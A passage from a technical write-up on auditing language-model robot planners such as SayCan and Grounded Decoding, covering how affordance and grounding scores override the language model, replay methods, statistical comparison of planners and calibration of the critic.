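After the robot executes a skill, the planner adds the skill's label to the prompt, without the scores or a reason. In the sponge example, the language model's input for the next step contains "I would: 1. find a sponge, 2." This text would be the same if "find a sponge" had received the highest language score, so the model continues from it in the same way.

The worked examples in the prompt strengthen the effect. They always follow "find" with picking up the same object, so once "find a sponge" is in the plan, "pick up the sponge" becomes a very likely continuation. On Google Research's demo page, "pick up the sponge" scores 1.00 at the step after "find a sponge", and the next-highest option scores 0.01.

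A single override can thus account for several lines of a printed plan. When "find a pepsi" outscores "done" in the two-sodas example, the robot will probably go on to pick up the pepsi, bring it to the user and put it down. The language model may well rank each of those three skills first, in which case only the first of the four lines is an override. Without that override, the plan would have ended before any of the four.

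The critic has no record of earlier overrides, which affect it only through what the robot did. If the critic wrongly vetoes a pick, its next score may be just as wrong, and the language model continues from a step that was chosen for no good reason. An auditor should record where the first override occurred and treat later language scores as partly a result of that override.

### Replaying the plan without affordance scores

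An auditor can see what the affordance scores changed by running the planner again with every affordance score set to 1. The combined score then equals the language score, and the planner always picks the language model's first choice. Ahn and colleagues tested this variant, which they call "No VF" (no value function), on their full set of instructions. They report how often its plans were correct, but not which steps the affordance scores changed.

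The two runs are easy to compare up to the first difference. After that, they have different prompts. For the sponge request, a replay might look like this:

| Step | With affordance scores | With every affordance score at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find a sponge | pick up the sponge |
| 2 | pick up the sponge | bring it to you |
| 3 | bring it to you | done |
| 4 | done | |

The two plans differ on every line, although only the first line of the original was an override. If the robot carries out both plans, the physical situations also differ, because in the replay it reaches for a sponge that isn't there. The failed pick stays in the prompt, so the language model continues as though the robot were holding the sponge.

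To find the individual overrides, the auditor should keep the original steps in the prompt. At step 2, for example, the language model receives "find a sponge" as step 1, as it did in the original run, and the auditor checks which label it scores highest. If the planner saved the language scores for all skills, the auditor can do this without a new run. The free replay instead shows what the language model would have planned if nothing had ever overruled it.

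Setting every score to 1 also removes the tenfold reduction for "done" and the rule against repeating completed skills, so the replayed plan may be shorter or more repetitive for reasons unrelated to what the robot can reach. Changing one source of scores at a time helps separate these effects. In the two-sodas example, "done" wins by 0.80 to 0.10 when every score is set to 1. When "done" stays at 0.1 and everything else is set to 1, "find a pepsi" wins by 0.10 to 0.08, as it did in the original run, so the constant for "done" is enough on its own to explain the override.

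In the sponge example, the same test indicates that the neural network's picking score decided the step. Changing only the distance score to 1 leaves finding ahead, 0.30 to 0.06, but changing only the picking score to 1 puts picking ahead, 0.60 to 0.285.

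## When scores are combined word by word in Grounded Decoding

A SayCan planner scores complete command labels from a fixed list, which becomes slow when commands have several parts. With 57 objects, there are more than 3,000 commands of the form "pick up [x] and place it on [y]". *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) removes the list. The language model writes the command itself, and a grounding function supplies a second score at every token, or word fragment. The grounding function can be any model or rule that scores how well text fits the robot's situation.

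### The decoding rule

A language model normally writes by giving every possible next token a probability, adding one token to the text, and starting again. Greedy search always adds the token with the highest probability. In its greedy form, Grounded Decoding adds the token with the highest product instead:

$$w_n = \arg\max_{w_n} \; p_{\text{LLM}}(w_n \mid w_{1:n-1}, \ell) \; p_{\text{G}}(w_{1:n} \mid s)$$

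Here $w_{1:n-1}$ is the text so far, $\ell$ is the instruction and $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The language probability covers only the new token, while the grounding function scores the whole text, including that token. When the model reaches an end mark, such as a full stop, the robot carries out the command.

Beam search, the slower alternative, keeps several partial texts, extends each one, and retains the few with the best scores. It can therefore still choose a text whose first word scored poorly.

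Huang and colleagues derive the product from Bayes' rule. For a command $w$, they reach

$$p(w \mid s, \ell) \propto \frac{p(w \mid \ell)\, p(w \mid s)}{p(w)}$$

and then drop the denominator. This takes three assumptions. The first, that the instruction and the state are independent, matters least, because it affects only a constant that is the same for every command.

Grounded Decoding also assumes that the instruction and the state are independent once the command is known, which is doubtful because the right command usually depends on both. Suppose the right command is "find the lime soda". We can infer that there may be no coke nearby if the user asked for any soda, but not if the user asked for a lime soda by name.

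The third assumption is that all texts are equally likely before considering the instruction or the state, which is why the denominator disappears. But language models give common phrases far higher probabilities than rare ones, so dropping the denominator favours common wording. Holtzman and colleagues propose a reweighting for multiple-choice answers that restores a division of this kind.

### Overrides inside a sentence

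In SayCan, an auditor can compare the language model's first choice with the skill selected, because the planner scores both labels in full. Grounded Decoding produces only one sentence, with each word selected by the product of its language and grounding scores, so there is no separate language model plan to compare it with. After the first few words, even the language model's probabilities depend on the grounding function, because the model continues from text selected partly by that function.

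The definition of an override and the ratio test apply to single tokens as well as to skills. Most tokens will show no override. For example, after "pick up the green block and", the word "place" is nearly certain whatever the scene looks like. The overrides that matter will usually occur at the few words that name an object, a colour or a location.

To find where grounding scores overruled the language model, the planner has to save the leading candidates at every position, with the language probability and grounding score of each. These records show which word the language model ranked first at each position, but not what it would have written on its own. To see that, an auditor also needs an unguided run from the start of each command, like the SayCan replay with every affordance score set to 1.

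Huang and colleagues chart the top ten candidates for a few key words under the language model, the grounding functions and their product. They rescale the numbers, which preserves the ratios within each set.

The method also needs access to the language model's token probabilities. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, ran Grounded Decoding on Llama 2, whose weights are public, because OpenAI's interface didn't return token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time.

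### Learned scores and readable rules

Huang and colleagues test Grounded Decoding on a simulated tabletop, in a simulated maze and in the SayCan kitchen, with different grounding functions in each.

| Grounding function | Setting | How it scores text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance | Tabletop | Highest value on a map of pick and place locations | Learned from demonstrations |
| Affordance | Maze | Predicted chance of completing the command | Learned by reinforcement |
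| Object detector | Kitchen | Highest detection score for the named object | Learned from images and text |
| Safety | Tabletop | Near zero if the text contains "red" or "knife" | Written by hand |
| Preference | Tabletop | 0.5 if the text names a preferred object, otherwise 0.1 | Written by hand |

When several functions apply, the planner multiplies them together.

The tabletop affordance comes from CLIPort, the network that also moves the arm. For an image and a piece of text, CLIPort gives each of 480 × 640 pixels one value as a place to pick from and another as a place to put something down. The affordance is the highest sum of the two:

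$$p_{\text{AF}}(w_{1:n} \mid s) = \max_{(x,y)} \big(u_{\text{pick}}(x,y) + u_{\text{place}}(x,y)\big)$$

This value is written as $p$, but it is an unnormalised score with no fixed range, not a probability. Adding ten to every value on a map wouldn't change which pixels CLIPort chooses, but it might change which words the planner chooses, because affordances of 2 and 4 differ by a factor of two, while 12 and 14 differ by a factor of less than 1.2. The printed formula also adds the two maps at the same pixel, although the robot picks up a block in one spot and puts it down in another. The program may instead take the maximum of each map separately, but an auditor would have to check the code.

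CLIPort learned from 50,000 demonstrations, each with a correct pick and a correct place location. A spot gets a high value when it resembles those the demonstrator chose, which is related to the chance of success but isn't an estimate of it. However, the tabletop robot uses CLIPort both to score a command and to carry it out, so it avoids the mismatch between policies in SayCan's kitchen robot. The maze agent also avoids this mismatch because its affordance is the value function of its own policy.

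The safety rule gives text that contains "red" or "knife" a tiny score, $\epsilon$, instead of 1 (before a rescaling that doesn't affect the choice). Huang and colleagues keep $\epsilon$ above zero so that the joint probability doesn't collapse to zero. The plan could therefore still include a knife if the language model gave it a high enough probability relative to the alternatives. The paper doesn't give the value of $\epsilon$, which determines how high that relative probability would have to be.

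Because the rule is readable, its flaws are easy to see. The hazards in the experiment are knives and red boxes, but the rule lowers the score of any command containing "red", even one that moves a red block to a safe place. It would also miss a knife that the language model called a blade.

The preference rule is milder. It favours two objects, picked at random for the experiment, by a factor of five.

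### Scoring unfinished commands

SayCan's value function always receives a complete label, whereas a grounding function in Grounded Decoding must also score fragments such as "pick", "pick up" and "pick up the". Huang and colleagues explain that "pick up" should score high if the robot can pick up any object, and that the score should drop only when the text names an object it can't pick up.

The networks in Grounded Decoding were trained to handle incomplete commands. CLIPort's training data included shortened commands, such as "pick up [x]" without the second half. For the maze, hiding parts of the commands during training taught the policy to treat "go to red" as a possible start of "go to red key" or "go to red door".

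Even a perfect score of this kind can mislead greedy search. In this invented example, a user wants to wipe up a spill. The robot can reach a sponge and a paper cup, but there are no paper towels. After "pick up the", the scores are as follows:

| Next word | Language probability | Grounding score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| paper | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 |
| sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |

"Paper" gets a high grounding score because the robot can pick up the paper cup. Greedy search adds the word, and the next choice is between two bad options:

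| Next word | Language probability | Grounding score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| towel | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| cup | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 |

The robot tries to wipe up the spill with a paper cup. The log records an override at "cup", where the grounding function correctly rejected "towel". The mistake happened one word earlier, at "paper", where there was no override, so an auditor who examines only the overrides would miss it.

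SayCan would have compared the complete labels and chosen the sponge. Beam search also chooses the sponge if it keeps both first words, because the sponge command's final score is 0.36 and the cup command's is $0.60 \times 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.027$.

A different grounding score would also fix the problem. It can average the feasibility of the possible continuations, weighted by how likely each is, instead of checking whether any of them is feasible. For "paper", this gives $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.90$, or about 0.05, and greedy search picks "sponge". *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, 2023) describes such a scorer for ordinary text, trained to predict the expected reward if the model continues from an unfinished response. However, the score for "paper" then depends on what the language model is likely to write next, and therefore on the request, so a low score no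 longer reflects the room alone.

### Counting feasibility more than once

The derivation and the decoding formula in *Grounded Decoding* don't quite match. The derivation ends with the language probability of the whole command times one grounding score for the whole command. The token-by-token version puts a grounding score inside the product:

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_{\text{LLM}}(w_n \mid w_{1:n-1}, \ell)\; p_{\text{G}}(w_{1:n} \mid s)$$

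Each $p_{\text{G}}$ covers all the text up to that point, so the first word's feasibility enters the product $N$ times and the last word's only once.

The repetition doesn't affect greedy search, because greedy search compares only tokens that follow the same text, and any factor from earlier words is the same for all of them. Beam search compares texts with different beginnings, so the repetition can change which text it selects.

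A planner might have to choose between "pick up the green block and place it on the brown box" and the same command with a blue block. If the blue block is rated 1.5 times as feasible from the word "blue" onward, and each word and the full stop are one token, then "blue" and the nine tokens after it each contribute a factor of 1.5, for a total of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The green block would need a language advantage of 58 to match that, instead of the 1.5 it would need if feasibility counted once. A difference in the feasibility of the target would count only three times, at "brown", "box" and the full stop.

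The remedy is to multiply the language probabilities as usual and apply only the latest grounding score:

$$\text{score}(w_{1:n}) = p_{\text{G}}(w_{1:n} \mid s) \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_{\text{LLM}}(w_k \mid w_{1:k-1}, \ell)$$

For a finished command, this equals the product in the derivation. Huang and colleagues' pseudocode is for greedy search, so it doesn't show which version their beam search used. Anyone auditing a planner that uses beam search should look for this line in the code first.

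### A detector's word in the robot's reasoning

The kitchen robot uses Grounded Decoding for only a few words. Before planning, a language model (InstructGPT) writes a first-person sentence of reasoning, called the robot's thought. In one example, the user asks for a bag of chips and the thought is "I will bring the [kettle chips]".

The brackets determine when the second model's scores are used. The prompt states that the robot always puts object names in brackets, and its worked examples do so. Huang and colleagues explain on the project website that the language model alone produces the opening bracket. The product of both models' scores then determines the words inside and the closing bracket, after which the language model continues by itself. The grounding function is OWL-ViT, an object detector that takes a phrase and an image and returns boxes with scores.

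Huang and colleagues print the raw scores for one request, which asks for a fruit and a soda that isn't coke. The language scores appear to be log-probabilities, which are converted to probabilities here in the third column.

| Object name | Language score | As a probability | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| grapefruit soda | −0.19 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| pepsi | −2.21 | 0.11 | 13.6 |
| lime soda | −3.54 | 0.03 | 2.5 |

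The generated thought is "I will find the [pepsi] and the [apple]", even though the language model gave "grapefruit soda" more than seven times the probability of "pepsi". The model's preference was reasonable because the printed prompt lists grapefruit soda among 18 objects in the scene, but the detector didn't find one.

It is unclear from the numbers whether the planner multiplies probabilities by detector scores or adds detector scores to log-probabilities. If it multiplies, grapefruit soda's detector score of zero puts it last. If it adds, the zero changes nothing, and grapefruit soda comes second, ahead of lime soda. Pepsi comes first either way, but in a scene without pepsi, a planner that adds the scores might send the robot looking for a soda that isn't there.

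A reader who sees only the thought would naturally assume that the language model alone chose "pepsi". The brackets mark words that the detector helped score, but they look the same whether or not its score changed the word. If a builder removes the brackets for readability, the text no longer shows where the detector was used.

The thought also hides the override from an audit of the plan. After writing it, the robot plans with SayCan's scoring method, using PaLM as the language model. Because the thought is now part of the prompt, "find a pepsi" will probably get both the highest language score and the highest combined score. A step-by-step check of the plan would then find no override, so the auditor has to start the check at the brackets.

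### The results of 2023

On the simulated tabletop, Huang and colleagues ran 20 tasks with 20 episodes each. Ten of the tasks had served as examples in the prompt or as training data. The ungrounded planner uses the same language model, InstructGPT, without any grounding function.

| Task category | Ungrounded | Greedy | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, seen | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Blocks and bowls, seen | 35% | 60% | 77% |
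| Box packing, seen | 11% | 79% | 78% |
| Letters, unseen | 19% | 37% | 41% |
| Blocks and bowls, unseen | 28% | 44% | 50% |

These are rates of complete success, so they include failures of the arm as well as the plan.

Grounding helped in every category, but greedy search did worse than no grounding on two tasks. Success fell from 50% to 45% for putting all the blocks on one side or corner, and from 45% to 30% for putting blocks in bowls of a different colour. These differences are one and three episodes, small enough to be chance. Beam search reached 70% and 55% on the same tasks, which fits the idea that greedy search sometimes commits too early.

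The largest gain was in box packing, where the ungrounded planner packed the brown box correctly in 5% of episodes and the grounded one in 100%. The gap isn't surprising, because Huang and colleagues enforced the safety and preference requirements only in the evaluation, and only the grounded planner had rules that expressed them. The examples in the prompt even violate the safety requirement by putting a strawberry in a red box and a knife in a picnic box. The result shows that a handwritten rule can overrule the patterns in a prompt's examples, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the learned affordance.

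Grounded Decoding reports maze success rates averaged over 100 random episodes. With step-by-step instructions, the ungrounded language model succeeded on 96% of easy tasks and 87% of medium ones, and grounding with beam search raised these rates to 100% and 97%. Grounding helped most when the instruction left out what the agent could see. Hard tasks took more than 100 moves and came with vague instructions such as "traverse the rooms to get to the goal". On these, the ungrounded model succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 78% for grounding with greedy search and 88% with beam search.

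The kitchen results show the same pattern. When the request named the object, Grounded Decoding and SayCan both planned correctly 85% of the time. When it didn't, as in "bring me a fruit", Grounded Decoding planned correctly 58% of the time and SayCan 33%. The robot completed 44% of these requests with Grounded Decoding and 25% with SayCan. The detector may not explain the whole 25-point gain in planning, because Grounded Decoding also writes a thought before planning and SayCan does not. Testing a planner that writes the thought but has no detector would show how much of the gain comes from the reasoning alone. The comparison also covers only ten vague requests.

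In a direct comparison, SayCan had a success rate of 64%, against 60% for Grounded Decoding with beam search and 50% with greedy search. But SayCan processed about 114 times as many language-model tokens as greedy search, while beam search processed only 4.3 times as many. These counts exclude the computation done by the grounding functions. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, identifies this extra computation as the weak point of token-level guidance, because the second model has to score every candidate token at every step.

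Hu and colleagues later tested Grounded Decoding against their own planner, ViLa, which uses GPT-4V to generate plans directly from images of the scene. On eight real tabletop tasks with ten variations each, Grounded Decoding succeeded 20% of the time, SayCan 13% and ViLa 80%. When the task was to bring an empty plate and the plate had fruit on it, Grounded Decoding always failed and ViLa always succeeded. Hu and colleagues also point out that a detector gives a score of zero to an object inside a closed cupboard, so a planner that relies on the detector can't include the object in its plan, even though opening the cupboard would solve the problem.

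Part of the gap may come from the difference between the language models, GPT-4V and Llama 2. Hu and colleagues respond that Llama 2 and GPT-4 scored about the same in simulation when neither had a grounding function.

The simulated tasks in Grounded Decoding also suggest that the benefit of grounding depends on the quality of the scores. For the letter tasks, Grounded Decoding took correct affordances from the simulator, and grounding raised Llama 2's success on unseen tasks from 15% to 42%. For blocks and bowls, the affordances came from CLIPort's unnormalised values, and success on unseen tasks rose only from 20% to 23%. The tasks also differ, so the scores may not explain the whole difference.

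### Guided decoding since then

Newer work still multiplies a language model's probabilities by a feasibility term, but looks further ahead. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that SayCan and Grounded Decoding offer only soft guidance, so they can still produce an infeasible plan. Even giving a token a score of zero doesn't guarantee a feasible plan, because the remaining tokens may all lead to dead ends.

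The planner multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of how likely the rest of the plan is to meet its constraints. To do this, it tracks the state of the scene, such as which containers are open and whether the robot is holding something. A token with no valid completion gets a score of zero, so every finished plan satisfies the constraints as written. If the planner can prove that a task is infeasible, it checks only the format.

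They compare several versions on 342 simulated household tasks with the small language model Llama 3 8B. The model alone solved 21.3% of the tasks. Adding a yes-or-no check on whether any valid completion remained raised this to 81.7%, and using the full estimate raised it to 90.4%. A plain search through the constraints, without a language model, solved 83.8%. In a planner like this, the constraints can determine most of a plan that reads as if a language model wrote it.

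The guarantee covers only the robot's estimate of the scene and the rules the builder has written down. On one benchmark, the handwritten rules about what each object allows wrongly rejected 17% of the reference plans. In 60 trials on a real arm, all the plans were valid, but the robot completed only 51 of them because of failures in perception and grasping.

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) applies the idea to robot models that output movements instead of text. It changes a model's action probabilities as little as possible while enforcing formal rules, including rules with time limits. The guarantee that the robot will follow these rules depends on the system having an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings.

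In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) point out that looking ahead is harder for movements than for text, because adding a token determines exactly what the new text will be, while the result of a movement also depends on the world. Their method adds an estimate of how well each candidate action keeps open a way to complete the task safely. In six simulated settings, it reduced the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, while success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's.

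To save time, the method reconsiders an action only when an alarm goes off. Otherwise, the robot carries out the original model's action without comparing it with any alternative. If the log shows no override at a step, the original action could have won the comparison, or no comparison could have taken place, so the log should also record whether the alarm went off, along with the scores.

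## Measuring whether overrides help

Tracing an override to its scores is not enough to determine whether it improved the plan. In 2022, Ahn and colleagues tested the overall effect of affordance scores by comparing plans made with and without them. With PaLM as the language model, 84% of the plans were correct with the scores and 67% without them. PaLM and FLAN, the other model they tested, had no visual input from the kitchen and are now several generations old, so the results don't predict how much the scores would help a planner built today.

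### The 2022 comparison

The test set had 101 instructions in seven families. Six families had 15 instructions each and varied the wording or the length of the task. The seventh, called "embodiment", had 11 instructions whose correct plan depended on the robot's current state. For example, the robot had to put a coke can on the far counter, starting with its gripper either empty or already holding the can.

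Three people judged each plan, which counted as correct if at least two agreed that it could fulfill the instruction. They judged the choice of skills, whether or not the robot carried them out. PaLM-SayCan completed 74% of the requests, but Ichter and Hausman give no completion rate for PaLM without affordance scores. The comparison therefore shows that the scores improved the plans, but it doesn't show how many more requests they helped the robot complete.

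Adding affordance scores raised PaLM's success rate on the embodiment family from 18% to 64% (from two correct plans to seven). That family made up about a tenth of the test but supplied five of the 17 additional correct plans. On the "structured language" family, which spells out the steps ("pick up the sponge and bring it to me"), the success rate was 93% with or without the scores.

An earlier version of the paper used FLAN and gives these planning rates:

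| Family | Instructions | Without affordance scores | With affordance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 33% | 67% |
| Unfamiliar nouns | 15 | 53% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar verbs | 15 | 53% | 80% |
| Structured language | 15 | 20% | 100% |
| Embodiment | 11 | 18% | 64% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | 60% | 73% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 20% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 38% | 70% |

Even when the instruction spelled out the steps, FLAN needed the affordance scores but PaLM didn't. On the embodiment family, the stronger model did no better, and both had the same 18% and 64%. This would be expected if the missing information was about the room, because a better text model still has no information about what is in the gripper. The exact match is partly luck, though, because the family has only 11 instructions.

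The total gain from affordance scores fell from 32 percentage points with FLAN to 17 with PaLM, but the scores removed about half of the failures in both cases. Whether they became less useful therefore depends on whether you measure the gain in percentage points or the share of failures removed.

The comparison removed the hand-set scores as well as the learned value function, so neither gain can be attributed to the value function alone. Some of the 17 additional plans may be due more to the constant score for "done" than to the neural network.

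### The free-generation baseline

Ahn and colleagues also tested a planner in which the language model writes the whole plan in its own words. A second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then replaces each step with the listed skill closest in meaning. With PaLM as the language model, this planner got 74% of the plans right.

The ten-point gap between 74% and 84% cannot be attributed to the critic alone, because this planner both lacks affordance scores and writes steps instead of scoring labels. Replacing the written steps with labels causes errors of its own. When asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the language model wrote "find a drink", and the text-comparison model changed this to "find a coke can". It had compared the labels only with the written step, not with the request for something to recover with.

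The free-generation baseline beat the scoring planner without affordance scores by seven points, even though neither had a critic. Some of the errors that affordance scores corrected may therefore have come from the scoring method, for example from its sensitivity to the length and wording of labels. With FLAN, free generation even beat SayCan on unfamiliar verbs, 87% to 80%. A builder deciding whether to add a critic should compare the planner that has one with the best planner available without one, which here was free generation.

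### Dividing the errors

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. They also write that failures on the embodiment instructions generally came from affordance misclassification. The scores thus helped most on embodiment instructions, where their mistakes also did the most damage.

The FLAN version lists the four embodiment instructions that failed. In two, the robot had to put a sponge on the close counter, starting with the sponge in its gripper in one case and a coke can in the other. The other two asked it to deal with an unnamed "something" left on the table or the counter.

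The 65/35 split is hard to check. PaLM-SayCan failed to plan correctly for 16 of the 101 instructions, and no whole number of failures out of 16 gives 65%. The FLAN version reports the same split for a planner with 30 failed plans. Perhaps the percentages include execution failures or count several errors in one plan.

SayCan chooses each step by multiplying a language model score by an affordance score, so blaming a failure on just one of them is partly a matter of convention. Ahn and colleagues attribute most failures on long tasks to the language model, which ended the plan too early. But lowering the fixed affordance score for "done" from 0.1 to 0.05 might have prevented some of those failures, so an auditor could equally blame that setting for them.

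The division also leaves out every successful plan, so it can't show how often the affordance scores corrected the language model's first choice or replaced a right choice with a wrong one.

### What a net gain can hide

PaLM produced 85 correct plans with affordance scores and 68 without. These totals don't show how many plans the scores fixed and how many they broke. The scores might have fixed 17 plans and broken none, or fixed 25 and broken 8.

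Affordance scores can also change which instructions a planner gets right without changing how many. On the structured instructions, each planner got 14 of 15 right. Both may have failed on the same instruction, or the scores may have corrected one plan and made another wrong.

In the published figures, the planner with affordance scores failed on 16 instructions, so the scores can't have broken more than 16 correct plans. Four of those failures were in the embodiment family, where the language model alone got only two plans right, so the scores can't have broken more than two there. That lowers the limit to 14 broken plans, and if the scores did break 14, they rescued 31.

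To narrow this range, an auditor needs the result of each instruction under both planners. The FLAN version of the paper lists individual results, but only for the planner with affordance scores.

The distinction matters to a builder because better affordance scores might recover some of the plans that overrides broke. If overrides fixed 25 plans and broke 8, then for 93 of the 101 instructions, at least one of the two planners was right. If overrides fixed 17 and broke none, there are no broken plans to recover, and the remaining failures need a different remedy.

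### A paired audit

An audit that separates rescued from broken plans has five steps.

1. Run the planner with and without affordance scores on the same instructions, starting from the same scenes.
2. At every step, log the ranking by language score and the ranking by combined score.
3. Have people judge the plans without knowing which planner produced them. If both planners produce the same plan from the same scene, use a single verdict for both.
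4. Pair the two verdicts for each instruction and count the four possible combinations.
5. Where the verdicts differ, find the first override and label it.

For the invented case of 25 rescued and 8 broken plans, step 4 gives this table:

| | Correct without scores | Incorrect without scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with scores** | 60 | 25 |
| **Incorrect with scores** | 8 | 8 |

The 60 instructions that both planners got right say nothing about which planner is better, and neither do the 8 that both got wrong. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, the 33 instructions on which the verdicts differ. If affordance scores made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either planner, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 8 is

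$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{33}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{33} \approx 0.005$$

The factor of two accounts for an equally uneven split in the other direction. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 220 tests, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the scores help overall. A split of 17 to 0 gives a probability of about 0.000015. Even the least favourable split that fits the published figures, 31 to 14, gives about 0.016, so the improvement in 2022 was probably real whatever the split.

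The calculation makes the result look stronger than it is because it treats the instructions as independent. The structured family mirrors the family with unfamiliar verbs, and one structured instruction appears on the list twice. Small changes in wording can also change a verdict. In the FLAN tests, SayCan planned correctly for "How would you throw away the jalapeno chips" and incorrectly for the same request without "the". Running the same planner twice under identical conditions would show how many verdicts change anyway.

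Recent robotics papers report paired results. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner on 150 household tasks with and without a tool that retrieves only the relevant parts of the scene description. The planner succeeded on 89% of tasks with the tool and 87% without it, a difference of three tasks. But the outcome changed on 23 tasks, of which 13 succeeded only with the tool and 10 only without it. A split that even is not statistically significant by McNemar's test, but someone who looked only at the success rates would conclude that the tool hardly affected the outcomes.

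If an auditor runs every instruction several times, each one has a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. *VoLo* (2026) uses a sign-flip test on such data. The test takes the difference in success rate for each task, recalculates the overall result with every possible combination of signs, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed result.

Each component should also be tested with the others in place, because its apparent gain can depend on which others are present. For this reason, *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) removes one component at a time from a complete robot system and compares the results on 100 matched episodes. Each source of affordance scores in a SayCan-style planner should be tested the same way.

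### Labelling individual overrides

Plan verdicts don't show which override made the difference. One plan may contain several, and a helpful override early on can't save a plan that a harmful one ruins later. Each override needs its own label:

- **Helpful:** the executed skill advanced the task, and the language model's first choice would have failed or achieved nothing.
- **Harmful:** the language model's first choice would have advanced the task, and the executed skill didn't.
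- **Neutral:** both would have advanced the task, as when the robot fetches a pepsi instead of a coke for someone who wanted any soda, or neither would have.

The label should depend on the step rather than on whether the whole request succeeds, because the robot may choose the right skill and then drop the can two steps later. In *NovaPlan* (2026), the planner selects among predicted courses of action, and the evaluation similarly counts how often the selected one is physically feasible, whether or not the robot completes the task.

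It is hard to tell whether an override helped because the robot never tried the language model's first choice. After a veto, the log contains a score of zero for picking up the sponge, but no attempt to pick it up. Treating the zero as proof that the pick would have failed assumes that the critic was right, which is what the audit is meant to test.

The most direct way to check an override is to restore the scene and make the robot try the rejected skill several times. One attempt isn't enough because a single success or failure could be luck. For the override to count as correct, the rejected skill's success rate has to be below the value at which the two skills would have tied. That value was 0.475 in the earlier sponge example, so ten attempts could probably distinguish a correct override from a bad mistake.

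A veto is much harder to justify. In the earlier example, the language model gave picking 0.98, and finding won with a combined score of 0.0095. Picking would have tied with an affordance score of $0.0095 / 0.98$, or about 1%. By the planner's formula, then, the veto was right only if the pick would succeed less than about once in a hundred attempts. Ten failures in a row don't establish that, since a pick with a 10% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time. Ruling out a 1% chance with the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 straight failures, but a few successes are enough to show that the veto was wrong.

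When repeated attempts on the robot are too slow or dangerous, a simulator can replace them. However, SayCan's value function was trained in simulation, so a test in the same simulator may reproduce the function's errors. People can also label the saved camera images. They can easily see whether a sponge is within reach, but they are less reliable at judging whether the robot's gripper can hold a crumpled bag of chips.

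A builder can also collect labels during ordinary testing by letting the robot follow the language model's first choice in a random tenth of overrides, except where a failed attempt could cause harm. The selection needs to be random because engineers choosing for themselves will tend to pick overrides that already look wrong.

Some overrides will remain unlabelled, and the auditor should report how many. Suppose a log contains 40 overrides, of which 20 were helpful, 6 harmful, 4 neutral and 10 unlabelled. The harmful share is then between 15% and 40%. Dropping the unlabelled overrides would give 20%, which is accurate only if they resemble the labelled ones. They probably differ, because many of them are likely to be vetoed picks.

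### Feasibility checks since 2025

Language models that receive images of the scene should need less correction, since they can detect, for example, when there is no sponge on the table. Recent tests suggest that explicit information about feasibility still improves their performance, though not on every task.

*CoPlanVLM* (2026) uses a vision-language model to plan paths for a team of robots, with obstacles marked on its input image. Without the marks, success fell by 40% when the robots had to reach set positions and by 18.3% on manoeuvring tasks, largely because the model chose inaccessible regions or missed important objects. On area-coverage tasks, the marks may have added noise. Another part of the system already discards unsafe points on those tasks, so the model had less need to reason about obstacles.

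In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), a planner for two-armed robots succeeded 45% of the time on average when it couldn't correct failed plans. Allowing corrections raised the success rate on every task. This gain comes from extra attempts as well as feasibility information, so it isn't directly comparable with SayCan's.

*Instruction-Augmented Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o planner succeeds more than 80% of the time with feasibility feedback and substantially less often without it. The test randomly sets each fact about the scene to true or false and counts a plan as successful if its actions are executable. Without the facts about what the robot can find and reach, it is very hard to produce an executable plan, so the test's design makes a large drop almost certain.

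Nam and colleagues report the largest of these effects. In their system, GPT-4o sets goals from a symbolic description of the scene rather than an image, and a conventional planning program turns those goals into actions and enforces each action's preconditions. When GPT-4o wrote the actions directly, success fell from 89% to 31%. Of the 88 tasks whose outcome changed, 87 succeeded only with the planning program. The program also divides tasks into smaller goals and supports replanning after a failure, so enforcing preconditions may not explain the whole difference.

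Each of the four tests removes marks on an image, chances to correct a plan, facts in a description or a whole planning program. The results support the general idea that a capable language model benefits from an outside check on what is possible. But none of the tests removes a multiplied affordance score, so they don't show how much SayCan's multiplication would add to a model that receives images of the room.

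Some current planners have no separate affordance score to remove. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes robots controlled by OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with the affordances written into the prompt as text. The model considers that text together with the request and the sensor data, so a log can't record separate rankings from before and after the affordances are considered. An auditor can still run the planner with and without the text and compare the paired results, but can't identify an override at a particular step.

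## Testing whether the critic was right

An override can be correct even when the affordance score behind it is wrong. In the earlier sponge example, picking had a score of 0.1 and needed 0.475 to tie with finding. If the real chance of a successful pick was 0.4, the robot was right to find the sponge first, even though the critic had underestimated that chance by a factor of four. The same error would cause a wrong override on a request where the language model scored picking four times as high as finding, because picking would lose with a score of 0.1 but win with the correct score of 0.4.

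To judge the critic as a whole, and not just one of its overrides, an auditor has to test it across its full range of scores.

### Comparing predicted and observed success

The basic test has five steps.

1. Choose skills and scenes that cover the whole range of scores, including skills the planner rejected. Leave out any skill whose failure could hurt someone or break something.
2. Save the raw value and the affordance score before the robot moves.
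3. Have the robot attempt the skill, whatever the planner would have chosen.
4. Ask people who haven't seen the score whether the attempt succeeded.
5. Group the attempts by score and compare each group's average score with its success rate.

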